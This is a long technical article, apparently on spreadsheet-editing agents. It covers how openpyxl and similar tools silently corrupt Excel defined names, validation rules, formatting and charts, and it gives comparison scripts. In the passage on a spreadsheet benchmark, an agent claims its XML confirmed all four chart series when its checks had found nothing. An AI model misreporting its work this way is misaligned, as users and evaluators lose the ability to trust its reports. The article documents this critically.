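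The damage can also affect names that don't refer to the deleted sheet. In *RefersToFormula for defined name changes after sheet re-order*, Avvaru (2015) reported a case in Apache POI, a Java library for Office files. The workbook had four sheets and a name, DB_NAMES, that referred to `sheet3!$A$2:$B$245`. Avvaru's program deleted sheet2, created it again and put the four sheets back in order. Afterwards, DB_NAMES kept its rows and columns but had a REF error in place of the sheet name. POI 3.7 had handled the same steps correctly.

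### Names that end up on the wrong sheet

Because `localSheetId` is a position, a program that reorders or deletes sheets has to renumber it. An older version of openpyxl did not. Hutchison's *deleting sheet results in unreadable workbook* describes a script that deleted unused sheets from a price template, leaving only IAD. The file still had four sheet-level names called DISCOUNT, numbered 0 to 3. IAD had moved from position 1 to position 0, so it now had the DISCOUNT numbered 0, which referred to a range on the deleted sheet DFW. Excel reported unreadable content and removed a named range to repair the file.

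openpyxl now attaches each sheet-level name to its worksheet and assigns the numbers again on saving. That makes reordering safe in most workbooks, but not in those with a chart sheet, which is a sheet that contains only a chart. openpyxl counts chart sheets when it reads a file, but openpyxl's writer numbers only the worksheets. Jones (2026), in *Problem with saving sheet scoped defined names*, demonstrated the fault with a chart sheet in first position and a worksheet with a named range in second. Loading and saving the workbook, without any edit, produced a file that caused an error in Excel. The name should have had the number 1, but openpyxl gave it 0, which is the chart sheet.

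The writer numbers print areas, print titles and filter ranges in the same loop, so a workbook can have this problem even if its owner never defined a name. If two worksheets follow the chart sheet, names from the second get the first one's number. A formula on the second sheet that uses one of these names then fails, or uses a workbook-level name with the same label if one exists.

### Names that disappear on saving

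openpyxl keeps most definitions as text, including formulas that it can't evaluate. Its documentation warns that it skips *dynamic* definitions, which depend on another name or on a table, and raises a warning. In openpyxl's code that applies to print areas. The case in openpyxl's *Print area cannot be parsed if it's a reference to a Table* is a print area defined as `InvoiceData[#All]`, which covers whatever the InvoiceData table covers. openpyxl used to crash on it. The change in openpyxl's *Fix print area being set to a table name* made the library issue a warning and ignore the print area instead. The script can now finish, but the saved workbook has no print area for that sheet, and Excel prints the whole sheet.

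The other reserved names are handled differently. The meanings in this table come from the standard's list, as quoted in *Range with reserved name*, and the last column comes from openpyxl's code.

| Reserved name | What it refers to | After an openpyxl re-save |
|---|---|---|
| `_xlnm.Print_Area` | the area to print | kept, unless openpyxl can't read it as a range |
| `_xlnm.Print_Titles` | rows or columns repeated on each page | kept |
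| `_xlnm._FilterDatabase` | the range under a filter | rebuilt from the sheet's AutoFilter, if it has one |
| `_xlnm.Criteria` | the conditions of an advanced filter | dropped without a warning |
| `_xlnm.Extract` | the output range of an advanced filter | dropped without a warning |

In openpyxl, a script can also destroy a name by defining a new one with the same label and scope. If an agent named its own helper cell TaxRate, every formula that relied on the original TaxRate would use the helper cell instead.

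LibreOffice, a free office suite, also has faults with names in the .xlsx files it saves. Its list of .xlsx bugs, *Dependency tree for Bug 104839*, includes open reports of a broken name that points to another file and of a name that Excel doesn't allow.

### Comparing names

Excel's own tools help only partly. The Name Manager displays the value, definition and scope of each name and can filter for names with errors, according to Microsoft's *Use the Name Manager in Excel*. The filter won't find TaxRate at 5%, and the dialog leaves out hidden names. A script can read all of them from the package. This one computes the expected ranges for a row inserted above row 4 of Inputs:

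```python
import posixpath, re, zipfile
from xml.etree import ElementTree as ET

RID = ("{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/officeDocument/"
       "2006/relationships}id")
AREA = re.compile(r"([^!]+)!\$([A-Z]+)\$(\d+)(?::\$([A-Z]+)\$(\d+))?")

def text(node):
    return "".join(t.text or "" for t in node.iterfind(".//{*}t"))

def content(cell, shared):
    kind = cell.get("t", "n")
    v, f = cell.findtext("{*}v"), cell.findtext("{*}f")
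    if f is not None:
        return "=" + f
    if kind == "inlineStr":
        return text(cell)
    if kind == "s":
        return shared[int(v)]
    return float(v) if kind == "n" and v else v

def names(path):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        def xml(part):
            return ET.fromstring(z.read(part))
        book = xml("xl/workbook.xml")
        rels = {r.get("Id"): r.get("Target")
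                for r in xml("xl/_rels/workbook.xml.rels")}
        shared = []
        if "xl/sharedStrings.xml" in z.namelist():
            shared = [text(s) for s in xml("xl/sharedStrings.xml")]
        order, cells = [], {}
        for s in book.iterfind("{*}sheets/{*}sheet"):
            order.append(s.get("name"))
            part = posixpath.join("xl", rels[s.get(RID)]).lstrip("/")
            for c in xml(part).iterfind(".//{*}c"):
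                cells[order[-1], c.get("r")] = content(c, shared)
    out = {}
    for n in book.iterfind("{*}definedNames/{*}definedName"):
        i = n.get("localSheetId")
        scope = ("workbook" if i is None else
                 order[int(i)] if int(i) < len(order) else "no sheet " + i)
        target, sample = (n.text or "").replace("'", ""), None
        if m := AREA.fullmatch(target):
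            sheet, c1, r1, c2, r2 = m.groups()
            c2, r2 = c2 or c1, r2 or r1
            target = (sheet, c1, int(r1), c2, int(r2))
            sample = (cells.get((sheet, c1 + r1)), cells.get((sheet, c2 + r2)))
        hidden = n.get("hidden") in ("1", "true")
        out[n.get("name").lower(), scope] = (hidden, target, sample)
    return out

def moved(target, sheet, at, count=1):
    if not isinstance(target, tuple) or target[0] != sheet:
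        return target
    s, c1, r1, c2, r2 = target
    return (s, c1, r1 + count * (r1 >= at), c2, r2 + count * (r2 >= at))

expected = {key: (hidden, moved(target, "Inputs", 4), sample)
            for key, (hidden, target, sample) in names("before.xlsm").items()}
edited = names("after.xlsm")
for key in sorted(expected.keys() | edited.keys()):
    if expected.get(key) != edited.get(key):
        print(key, expected.get(key), "->", edited.get(key))
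```

The script converts labels to lower case because Excel ignores case in names. It translates `localSheetId` into a sheet name so that a legitimate reordering of the sheets doesn't look like a change of scope. It also ignores the quotation marks that openpyxl puts around sheet names when it rewrites print areas.

The sample is the first and last cell of each range. It can reveal that a sort has left a name on the wrong row, which the address alone doesn't show. The address is still necessary, because a sample can match by coincidence. All twelve amounts on Orders are 100, so a name for C2:C13 that should have grown to C14 would have the same sample whether or not it grew. If the user asked for a new tax rate, the sample should change, so the label beside the cell is a better comparison.

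If a definition is a constant, a formula, a list of ranges or a set of print titles, the script compares only its text, so somebody has to check any addresses inside it separately after an insertion. A definition with a relative reference has no single target to compute. For example, if the owner defines a name as `B1` while A1 is the active cell, the name means "the cell to the right", and a formula in C10 that uses it refers to D10.

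Suppose the Inputs sheet has a print area of A1:B5. After the agent adds the inflation rate with openpyxl, the comparison looks like this:

| Line | Original | Expected | Edited file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxRate: scope | workbook | workbook | workbook | none |
| TaxRate: hidden | no | no | no | none |
| TaxRate: definition | `Inputs!$B$5` | `Inputs!$B$6` | `Inputs!$B$5` | expected change missing |
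| TaxRate: resolved range | Inputs B5 | Inputs B6 | Inputs B5 | expected change missing |
| TaxRate: contents | 20% | 20% | 5% | wrong cell |
| Print area of Inputs | A1:B5 | A1:B6 | A1:B5 | expected change missing |

The wrong tax is harder to catch in a printout because the stale print area now ends at the discount rate and leaves out the tax rate.

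## Data validation and conditional formatting: rules dropped on saving

A dropdown can disappear even if the script doesn't move any cells. Maurer reports in *List-Data-Validation lost from source file* that one was lost after two openpyxl calls, one to load the workbook and one to save it under a new name.

### How the file stores an input rule

In the example workbook, suppose that column A of Orders has the month, column B the region and column C the amount. The dropdown fed by Lists covers the regions in B2:B13. In the worksheet part of Orders, the rule can look like this:

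```xml
<dataValidation type="list" allowBlank="1" showErrorMessage="1" sqref="B2:B13">
  <formula1>Lists!$A$2:$A$6</formula1>
</dataValidation>
```

The defaults in this table come from Microsoft's *2.6.5 CT_DataValidation*.

| Setting | What it controls | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| `sqref` | the cells that the rule covers | (required) |
| `type` | the kind of rule, such as a list, a whole number or a custom formula | no restriction |
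| `operator` | the comparison, for rules with limits | between |
| `formula1`, `formula2` | the source of a list, or the limits | depends on the type |
| `errorStyle` | whether the alert blocks a wrong entry or only warns | blocks it |
| `showErrorMessage` | whether there is an alert at all | no alert |
| `allowBlank` | whether an empty entry is valid | not valid |

If `showErrorMessage` is off, Excel still shows the dropdown but accepts anything a user types. In *Validation rules are just not working from Openpyxl 3.1.0*, a user reports that the lists their script created worked in version 3.0.10 but stopped producing an alert from 3.1.0. The script never sets `showErrorMessage`, so the likely cause is a changed default in openpyxl.

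Setting another attribute, `showDropDown`, to "true" hides the dropdown in practice, although Microsoft states that "true" displays it. The openpyxl change log lists a second name for the setting, `hide_drop_down`, "because that is how Excel works".

### How the file stores a formatting rule

A conditional formatting rule also has a range, a type and usually a formula. This one highlights amounts above 150:

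```xml
<conditionalFormatting sqref="C2:C13">
  <cfRule type="cellIs" operator="greaterThan" priority="1" dxfId="0">
    <formula>150</formula>
  </cfRule>
</conditionalFormatting>
```

The rule gets its highlight colour through `dxfId="0"`, which points to the first entry in a list of partial formats in `xl/styles.xml`, so a change to that list can change the colour without touching the rule. When several rules cover the same cell, Excel applies the one with the smallest priority number first, and a rule with `stopIfTrue` keeps later ones from applying.

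### Which rules go into the extension list

Microsoft's *[MS-XLSX]*, the documentation of Excel's additions to the standard, names eight kinds of content for a worksheet part's extension list: conditional formatting, data validation, sparklines (tiny charts inside cells), slicers, timelines, protected ranges, ignored errors and web extensions. In the extension list, the region dropdown looks like this, without the namespace declarations:

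```xml
<extLst>
  <ext uri="{CCE6A557-97BC-4B89-ADB6-D9C93CAAB3DF}">
    <x14:dataValidations count="1">
      <x14:dataValidation type="list" allowBlank="1" showErrorMessage="1">
        <x14:formula1><xm:f>Lists!$A$2:$A$6</xm:f></x14:formula1>
        <xm:sqref>B2:B13</xm:sqref>
      </x14:dataValidation>
    </x14:dataValidations>
  </ext>
</extLst>
```

Microsoft's restrictions on formulas largely determine which rules can go where:

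| Rule | Ordinary element | Extension list |
|---|---|---|
| Dropdown with its source on the same sheet | yes | no |
| Dropdown with its source on another sheet | yes | yes |
| Formatting formula with an address on another sheet | no | yes |
| Data bar | basic settings | newer settings, such as a border |
| Icon set with individually chosen icons | no | yes |

The second row explains why the region dropdown survived a re-save in the earlier examples, where its rule was in the ordinary element. Excel may instead write the rule to the extension list if it refers directly to cells on another sheet, which versions before 2010 did not allow. The dropdown looks the same to the owner in both cases. A dropdown that refers to its source by a defined name, the usual solution before 2010, doesn't need the extension.

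One data bar can have settings in both places. The ordinary rule has the priority and the basic bar, and an identifier connects it to the newer settings in the extension list. Without those settings, Excel falls back on the original formula, which docx4java reproduces in *dataBar (Data Bar)*:

*length = minLength + (value − min) / (max − min) × (maxLength − minLength)*

By default, the bars in an older data bar rule range from 10% to 90% of the column width. If the values run from −50 to 100, the bar for −50 fills 10% of the width, the bar for zero 37% and the bar for 100 90%. A newer data bar rule can draw −50 in another colour on the opposite side of an axis. If saving removes the newer settings, −50 looks like a small positive amount.

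### What openpyxl removes

When openpyxl loads a worksheet with these extensions, it prints a warning such as "Data Validation extension is not supported and will be removed", then saves the sheet without them. If the region dropdown is in the extension list, an agent that uses openpyxl to change one amount on Orders also deletes the dropdown. The existing regions stay in their cells, but a colleague can now type "Nroth" without getting an alert.

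Several users have lost validation rules this way. In *Type of data validation being removed when saving excel file*, Leah describes dropdowns that took their entries from a sheet called lookups. Re-saving the workbook removed the dropdowns and their attached notes. When Leah typed the entries into the rule as a comma-separated list instead, the dropdown survived. That fits the formula restrictions, since a typed list doesn't refer to another sheet.

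*Openpyxl loses data validations referencing lists of cells for drop-downs when loading* describes a public real estate form with a hidden sheet named Lists. Openpyxl dropped the form's dropdowns when it loaded the file, and unhiding the sheet made no difference. The user planned to recreate the rules by hand before saving.

Saving can also damage typed lists. Microsoft's *2.4.66 list* describes a separate element that Excel uses for lists whose entries need quotation marks, such as 1,1 and 1,2 where a comma is the decimal sign. Sypniewski (2023), in *Data Validation /commas and semicolons*, reports that loading and saving a workbook removed the formula from a list of this kind. The element isn't part of the extension list, so openpyxl's extension warning doesn't cover it.

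All these reports come from people writing their own scripts, not from tests of AI agents. But an agent's script calls the same load and save functions, so it would drop the same rules from the same workbook.

### A warning that is easy to miss

The warning gives the type of extension but not the sheet, the range or the rule. By default, Python prints identical warnings from the same line of code only once, so one line in the log can represent losses on several sheets. The warning appears while the workbook is loading, before the agent has changed anything, and the script then finishes normally, so an agent that checks only for error messages or wrong cell values has no reason to stop. Many scripts turn off all warnings to keep their output short.

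Two lines at the top of a script turn this warning into an error:

```python
import warnings
warnings.filterwarnings("error", message=".*extension is not supported")
```

`load_workbook` then fails before the script can save a damaged file, so the agent has to choose another way to edit the workbook. But this doesn't catch losses that openpyxl never warns about, such as Sypniewski's list.

### The dispute over unsupported extensions

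Users have been asking for a fix since at least 2017. In *openpyxl data validation read write without treatment*, Clark said that the library supports data validation as defined in the original standard, but not Microsoft's later additions. He suggested adjusting the rules so that openpyxl could handle them, but the user couldn't change the workbook because it was a standard file. Clark replied that support for the additions might come at some point but wasn't a priority, and that he was surprised to hear of validation disappearing completely.

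In 2020, in the thread where Steve B. asked about the warning, Clark repeated that ordinary conditional formats work and only "some extended formats" don't. Another message proposed an optional add-on for such features, which people would use at their own risk, and a bounty to pay for its upkeep.

A more modest request, in *Possibility for pass-through on non-standard data validation*, is for openpyxl to copy an extension without reading it if the script hasn't touched the extension's sheet. Maurer also wondered why openpyxl rewrites sheets that a script never modifies.

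Clark is right that these rules are Microsoft's additions, although the extension list that contains them is part of the standard. Copying a whole untouched sheet would be risky, because its cells refer by number to text and styles in other parts of the file, which openpyxl rewrites. Copying only the extension is more realistic. Microsoft puts the addresses in common elements, such as `xm:f` and `xm:sqref`, so that even software that doesn't recognise the extension can update them when cells move.

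Copying the extension list without reading it also has limits. Formatting priorities must be unique across the ordinary rules and the extension list, so a library that adds a rule could reuse an existing priority number. If a script deletes the Lists sheet, a copied dropdown would refer to a sheet that no longer exists. Still, a user who changes one amount on the Orders sheet would clearly be better off keeping the dropdown this way than losing it.

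*Draft*, a proposed change to openpyxl's code, begins adding full support for both extensions. Its author expected conditional formatting to be harder because it has many more options and one rule can be split between two places. The openpyxl change log lists no such support up to version 3.1.3, from May 2024.

### Rules that survive but change

A rule can also stay in the file but cover the wrong cells. When a script inserts a row with openpyxl, the script has to update the ranges of any affected rules itself. If it inserts a row above row 5 of Orders without doing so, the last order moves to row 14 but the dropdown still covers B2:B13, so the region in B14 has no rule.

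Harris, in *openpyxl messing up existing DataValidation in excel sheet*, found that openpyxl misread validation rules when loading a workbook. It read a rule shared by cells C15 and C28 as covering all fourteen cells in C15:C28. Elsewhere in the workbook, the source for C13 moved from row 6 to row 5. The sources contained relative addresses, which Excel interprets from the first cell of the rule's range, so a wrong range can also produce a wrong source.

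The openpyxl change log lists a fix for merged validation ranges in version 2.5.0-b1, from October 2017, that matches this fault. Version 2.6.1 fixed a bug that loaded only the last formatting rule for a range, and version 3.0.6 fixed one that damaged the borders applied by formatting rules when a file was re-saved. The result of a re-save therefore depends on the openpyxl version in the agent's environment.

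Agents that control Excel directly can damage validation even when no library re-saves the file. Pasting a copied cell over a validated one replaces the target's rule with the copied cell's, or removes it if the copied cell has none. Pasting only the value keeps the rule, but Excel doesn't check the new value against it. Excel also doesn't check values written by a macro or a library, so an agent can put "Nroth" into B5 while the dropdown is intact.

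Copying and inserting cells can also split a formatting rule into fragments. For example, Excel may replace a rule for C2:C13 with one for C2:C5 and C7:C13 and another for C6. A rule with a fixed limit, such as 150, still works in every cell, but a rule that highlights amounts above the average doesn't, because it calculates the average from its own range. Suppose C6 is 300 and the other eleven amounts are 100. Before the split, the average is about 117, and Excel highlights C6. After the split, Excel compares C6 only with itself, and the highlight disappears.

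### Why a checker can miss the loss

A checker that loads both files with openpyxl finds the region dropdown in neither, so the edited file passes, as it does with a lost slicer. Leah saw the same omission when she printed the sheet's validation rules. The output listed the typed lists but not the dropdowns that used lookups, even though the file on disk still contained them.

Loading the original file triggers a warning and loading the re-saved file doesn't, so a checker that records warnings would at least detect that an extension is gone. To identify which rule was lost, the checker has to read the XML.

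An easy way to test a checker for this blind spot is to delete the `extLst` element from a copy of a workbook that has a dropdown in the extension list, then have the checker compare the copy with the original. A checker that reports no difference can't detect the loss.

### Comparing rules cell by cell

Comparing the XML of the rules directly produces false alarms. Excel may split a rule into fragments, and an agent may recreate a lost dropdown in the ordinary element. It is better to expand each rule to the cells it covers and compare what applies to each cell. This script does so for data validation, in both the ordinary element and the extension list:

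```python
import posixpath, re, zipfile
from xml.etree import ElementTree as ET

RID = ("{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/officeDocument/"
       "2006/relationships}id")
DEFAULTS = {"type": "none", "errorStyle": "stop", "operator": "between",
            "allowBlank": "0", "showDropDown": "0", "showInputMessage": "0",
            "showErrorMessage": "0", "errorTitle": "", "error": "",
            "promptTitle": "", "prompt": ""}
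REF = re.compile(r"(?<![\w.$])(\$?)([A-Z]{1,3})(\$?)(\d+)(?![\w(.!])")

def column(letters):
    n = 0
    for ch in letters:
        n = 26 * n + ord(ch) - 64
    return n

def covered(rule):
    cells = set()
    for area in (rule.get("sqref") or rule.findtext("{*}sqref")).split():
        ends = re.findall(r"([A-Z]+)(\d+)", area)
        (c1, r1), (c2, r2) = ends[0], ends[-1]
        cells |= {(row, col) for row in range(int(r1), int(r2) + 1)
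                  for col in range(column(c1), column(c2) + 1)}
    return cells

def meaning(rule, sheet, top, left):
    def distance(m):
        fixed_col, col, fixed_row, row = m.groups()
        r = row if fixed_row else f"[{int(row) - top}]"
        c = column(col) if fixed_col else f"[{column(col) - left}]"
        return f"R{r}C{c}"
    plain = {"true": "1", "false": "0"}
    out = DEFAULTS | {k: plain.get(v, v) for k, v in rule.items()
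                      if k in DEFAULTS}
    if out["type"] in ("list", "custom", "none"):
        del out["operator"]
    parts = [p for p in rule if not p.tag.endswith("}sqref")]
    for i, part in enumerate(parts, 1):
        text = "".join(part.itertext()).strip().replace("'", "")
        out[f"formula{i}"] = REF.sub(distance, text.replace(sheet + "!", ""))
    return out

def validations(path):
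    out = {}
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        def xml(part):
            return ET.fromstring(z.read(part))
        rels = {r.get("Id"): r.get("Target")
                for r in xml("xl/_rels/workbook.xml.rels")}
        for s in xml("xl/workbook.xml").iterfind("{*}sheets/{*}sheet"):
            name = s.get("name")
            root = xml(posixpath.join("xl", rels[s.get(RID)]).lstrip("/"))
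            for rule in root.iterfind(".//{*}dataValidation"):
                cells = covered(rule)
                top = min(row for row, col in cells)
                left = min(col for row, col in cells)
                found = meaning(rule, name, top, left)
                out.update({(name, cell): found for cell in cells})
    return out

before, after = validations("before.xlsm"), validations("after.xlsm")
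for key in sorted(before.keys() | after.keys()):
    if before.get(key) != after.get(key):
        print(key, before.get(key), "->", after.get(key))
```

The function `meaning` rewrites relative addresses as offsets from the first cell of the range, so a rule and its fragments give the same result. It also removes the sheet's own name from addresses. Ranges without row numbers, such as B:B, have to be handled separately. The rule for moved references in the section on defined names gives the ranges and sources expected after an insertion.

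For conditional formatting, the listing should contain the partial format itself instead of its `dxfId`, and the order of the rules on each cell instead of their priority numbers. It should also join the two halves of a data bar by their identifier. For rules that depend on the whole range, such as data bars, colour scales and averages, it must also keep the range, or it won't show the fault in C6.

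The table shows the region dropdown in two invented outputs. In one, the agent only re-saved the workbook with openpyxl 3.1. In the other, it noticed the loss and created a new rule, but set only the type, source and range.

| Line | Original | Re-saved | Recreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells covered | B2:B13 | none | B2:B13 |
| Source | `Lists!$A$2:$A$6` | none | `Lists!$A$2:$A$6` |
| Alert for a wrong entry | on | none | off |
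| Result of typing "Nroth" | rejected | accepted | accepted |

The recreated dropdown looks right when a user clicks on it, and it would pass a check of only its range and source. Switching the alert back on doesn't correct region names that colleagues have already misspelled, because Excel checks an entry only when someone types it. Excel's Circle Invalid Data command marks existing values that break a rule, but only after the rule is restored.

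## Charts: series that plot the wrong range or disappear

A chart's references, like a dropdown's, can become stale when cells move. Excel then plots whatever the old addresses now contain, without showing an error. Re-saving the file can also remove a chart, or keep its data but change its appearance.

### How the file stores a chart

Suppose the chart in the example workbook is a column chart on Orders, with one column per month. The drawing part connects the sheet to the chart part and gives each object an *anchor*, which fixes its position. An anchor usually records the cells under the object's top-left and bottom-right corners. It counts rows and columns from 0, so a chart that starts in E4 has row 3 and column 4. The anchor also contains a frame with the chart's name.

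In the chart part, each plotted line or set of bars is a *series*. Shortened, the series for the order amounts looks like this:

```xml
<c:ser>
  <c:tx><c:strRef><c:f>Orders!$C$1</c:f> ... </c:strRef></c:tx>
  <c:cat><c:strRef><c:f>Orders!$A$2:$A$13</c:f> ... </c:strRef></c:cat>
  <c:val>
    <c:numRef>
      <c:f>Orders!$C$2:$C$13</c:f>
      <c:numCache>
        <c:ptCount val="12"/>
        <c:pt idx="0"><c:v>100</c:v></c:pt>
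        ...
      </c:numCache>
    </c:numRef>
  </c:val>
</c:ser>
```

The three `f` elements are *series references*, which give the cells for the series name, the axis categories and the values. According to docx4java's *f (Formula)*, a reference can also contain a defined name instead of an address, so a broken name can break a chart too. Scatter charts use `xVal` and `yVal` in place of `cat` and `val`. A series can also hold fixed numbers with no reference, in which case the chart doesn't update when the cells change.

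A chart can store, beside the reference, "a cache of the last values used", in the words of the standard, which Microsoft quotes. Microsoft's *StringCache Class* describes a similar cache for text, which holds the last strings the chart used. The schema in docx4java's *numRef (Number Reference)* requires the reference but makes the cache optional.

Excel 2016 introduced waterfall, sunburst, treemap and several other charts in a newer format. These charts are stored in their own parts, such as `xl/charts/chartEx1.xml`, and use a different XML vocabulary. The ranges are in a block at the top of the part, and each series refers to its data by number. Excel may use a hidden defined name, such as `_xlchart.v1.0`, where an older chart has a cell address. In the drawing part, a wrapper holds two alternatives, the chart itself and a text box for programs that can't draw it.

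### A blank row above January

Suppose a user asks an agent to insert an empty row between the headings and the orders. The agent's script calls `insert_rows(2)` and saves the file. January moves to row 3 and December to row 14, but the chart's references don't change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reference for the values | `Orders!$C$2:$C$13` | `Orders!$C$2:$C$13` |
| Contents of those cells | twelve amounts of 100 | a blank, then eleven amounts of 100 |
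| Contents of the category cells | January to December | a blank, then January to November |
| Cached values | twelve amounts of 100 | twelve amounts of 100 |

The chart's range now starts with a blank cell and leaves out December. In a line chart, if blank cells are set to `gap`, the line starts one position late. If they are set to `zero`, it starts at zero and jumps to 100, which looks like a real change in orders.

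The last row of the table shows why the fault can stay hidden. The openpyxl library keeps the reference and the cache in separate fields and writes both back unchanged. A previewer or converter that draws the chart from the cache therefore shows all twelve months with the right labels. The gap appears when Excel redraws the chart from the cells.

Counting charts doesn't detect this damage, because openpyxl lists one chart for the Orders sheet both before and after the edit. Comparing the chart's references or cached data doesn't detect it either, since neither has changed.

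If the user had inserted the row in Excel, the references would cover rows 3 to 14. The chart would also move down one row, to E5, unless someone had fixed its position. `insert_rows` does not move the chart's anchor. One row hardly matters, but after 20 rows are inserted, the chart may cover part of a table that used to end above it.

### Charts that openpyxl used to drop

Early versions of openpyxl could create charts but not read them. The documentation at the time, *Charts*, warned that charts in existing workbooks "will be lost". In *Existing charts in excel document get whiped out if I open*, the user Agent Smith reported that a script that only loaded a workbook and saved it under another name preserved everything except the charts.

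According to the openpyxl change log, version 2.5.0-a2 added "Read support for charts" in June 2017. Many charts still caused trouble, as the later fixes show:

| Version | Date | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5.0-a3 | August 2017 | pie charts made loading fail |
| 2.5.0-b1 | October 2017 | openpyxl ignored the axis scaling of existing charts |
| 2.5.4 | June 2018 | openpyxl couldn't read files with 3D charts |
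| 2.6.2 | March 2019 | chart colours changed after saving |
| 3.0.4 | June 2020 | openpyxl couldn't read bubble charts |
| 3.1.0 | January 2023 | new support for the border and fill of the whole chart |

An edit on one sheet can damage a chart on another. In *Title of existing charts get broken*, Pinnow describes writing one number into the first sheet of a workbook, after which the chart on the second sheet lost its title.

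The openpyxl tutorial used to warn that "images and charts will be lost", according to a reply in the forum thread *Openpyxl*, but the current tutorial mentions only shapes. The advice that openpyxl deletes all charts is therefore out of date, though an agent whose environment has an old version of the library will still delete charts.

### What survives a re-save today

openpyxl's chart reader lists 16 chart types, all in the older format. They are the area, bar, line, pie, doughnut, radar, scatter, bubble, stock and surface charts, some of them with a 3D version, and the pie chart that splits off small slices into a second plot. Column charts count as bar charts.

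Waterfall, sunburst and treemap charts aren't on the list. When openpyxl reads XML, it silently skips elements it doesn't know, including the wrapper around these newer charts. It then reads the chart's anchor as empty and leaves the chart out of the saved file. If Orders had a waterfall chart, changing one amount with openpyxl and saving would delete the chart.

For the older types, the code that openpyxl uses to read a chart and the code that openpyxl uses to write it show which settings get through:

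| Setting | After a re-save |
|---|---|
| Series references and caches | kept |
| Title, legend and layout | kept |
| Treatment of blank and hidden cells | kept |
| Border and fill of the whole chart | kept since 3.1.0 |
| Walls and floor of a 3D chart | kept |
| Viewing angle of a 3D chart | not copied |
| Style number and rounded corners | not copied |
| Font settings for the whole chart | lost |
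| Text boxes and arrows inside the chart | lost |
| Chart protection and print settings | lost |

Another missing setting is `autoTitleDeleted`. Excel can give a chart with a single series an automatic title, and this setting records that the owner removed that title. After a re-save, the title can come back. When openpyxl writes a chart, it also leaves out extension lists, where Excel stores data labels taken from a range of cells, so those labels lose their source.

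openpyxl also replaces the frame around each chart. It renames the charts on each sheet "Chart 1", "Chart 2" and so on, so a macro that looks for a chart by its old name will no longer find it. It doesn't copy the alternative text that screen readers use. Charts built on pivot tables can lose other features, such as the filter buttons that Ignacio C reports losing after a save in *Pivot chart get modified after saving XLSM file*.

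Scripts can also lose a chart when they copy a sheet. According to the openpyxl tutorial, `copy_worksheet` copies cells and some sheet settings but not charts or images. If an agent duplicates the Orders sheet with it to start a new year, the new sheet has the orders but no chart.

Using LibreOffice instead doesn't remove the risk. The agents in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet tasks, can use both LibreOffice and openpyxl. LibreOffice's *[META] XLSX (OOXML) bug tracker* has open reports of a combined column and line chart that lost all but one of its columns on saving, and of legends that disappeared. These individual reports don't show how often ordinary charts are affected.

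### Lost shapes

People often explain a chart with a text box or an arrow beside it. In *Shapes and Text in shape getting lost when saving*, a user saved a workbook with openpyxl and lost its shapes and the text inside them. Text lost this way may be the only note that, for example, the March figure excludes returns.

A chart grouped with a text box also disappears, because the file reader looks for charts directly under an anchor and not inside a group.

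The openpyxl warning about shapes is an unreliable indicator of what was lost. Version 3.0 issues it only if it fails to interpret the drawing part. According to the message, openpyxl supports only charts and images, and shapes will be lost. But the function then returns empty lists of charts and images, so everything in that drawing is lost. If openpyxl can interpret the drawing, it drops the shapes without this warning.

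### A sunburst chart that the evaluator couldn't find

The losses described so far are all inferred from how the software works or from a constructed example. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that had to add a chart of expenses by department, category and subcategory. The chart had to be a sunburst, which shows a hierarchy as nested rings.

The agent found that neither openpyxl nor XlsxWriter, another Python library, supports sunburst charts. It considered inserting an image or approximating the chart with nested doughnuts, but rejected both because the task asked for a sunburst. It unpacked the workbook package, wrote `chartEx1.xml`, added the relationships and content types, and zipped the files again. It then checked that the archive was intact and contained the new part, but did not check whether any program recognised the chart. The evaluator reported that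 the workbook had "no chart objects to export", and the task failed.

The agent's XML may have been faulty, or the evaluator may have been able to find only charts in the older format. The case includes no result from Excel, which could have shown which it was. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* argues that nested doughnut charts would probably have earned partial credit. They would also have been safer for a real user, as long as the agent explained the substitution, because the agent could have checked them with the tools it had.

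This was a failure to add a chart, not damage to an existing one, but a checker that can't recognize newer chart types also won't detect when one of those charts disappears. Testing the checker on a sunburst chart saved by Excel would show whether it has this problem.

A second case in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* shows other ways to miss a chart. The same model combined two bar charts to imitate a type that openpyxl doesn't support, then tried to verify the result:

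- The tool for viewing workbooks showed only cells.
- openpyxl listed only the series of the first bar chart.
- A text search for `<c:barChart>` found nothing.

The agent nevertheless stated that the XML confirmed all four series. The output met three of 23 criteria.

The search failed because it matched literal text, and Excel and openpyxl write the same chart tags differently. Excel uses the prefix `c:`, while openpyxl declares the chart vocabulary as the default and omits the prefix. XML software treats the two forms as equal. A user in *charts blank randomly on Excel* noticed the difference when comparing files from the two programs.

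### Comparing charts

A component listing for charts should follow the relationships from each sheet and cover both formats. Loading the files with openpyxl isn't enough, particularly in read-only mode, which leaves out charts altogether. This script records each chart's sheet, position and type. For each series it lists the references, the *resolved values* (what the referenced cells contain now) and the cached values:

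```python
import posixpath, re, zipfile
from xml.etree import ElementTree as ET

RID = ("{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/officeDocument/"
       "2006/relationships}id")
AREA = re.compile(r"(.+)!\$([A-Z]+)\$(\d+)(?::\$([A-Z]+)\$(\d+))?")
FIELDS = {"tx", "cat", "val", "xVal", "yVal", "bubbleSize"}

def column(letters):
    n = 0
    for ch in letters:
        n = 26 * n + ord(ch) - 64
    return n

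def plain(value):
    try:
        return f"{float(value):.15g}"
    except ValueError:
        return value.strip()

def text(node):
    return "".join(t.text or "" for t in node.iterfind(".//{*}t"))

def fields(root):
    for plot in root.iterfind(".//{*}plotArea/*"):           # older format
        kind = plot.tag.split("}")[1]
        for ser in plot.iterfind("{*}ser"):
            name = ser.findtext("{*}tx//{*}f")
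            for part in ser:
                field = part.tag.split("}")[1]
                if field in FIELDS:
                    yield kind, name, field, part
    kind = "+".join(s.get("layoutId") for s in root.iterfind(".//{*}series"))
    for data in root.iterfind(".//{*}chartData/{*}data"):    # newer format
        for part in data:
            yield kind, data.get("id"), part.get("type"), part

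def charts(path):
    cells, found, out = {}, [], set()
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        def xml(part):
            return ET.fromstring(z.read(part))

        def related(part):
            folder, file = posixpath.split(part)
            rels = f"{folder}/_rels/{file}.rels"
            if rels not in z.namelist():
                return {}
            return {r.get("Id"): posixpath.normpath(posixpath.join(
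                        "/" + folder, r.get("Target"))).lstrip("/")
                    for r in xml(rels)}

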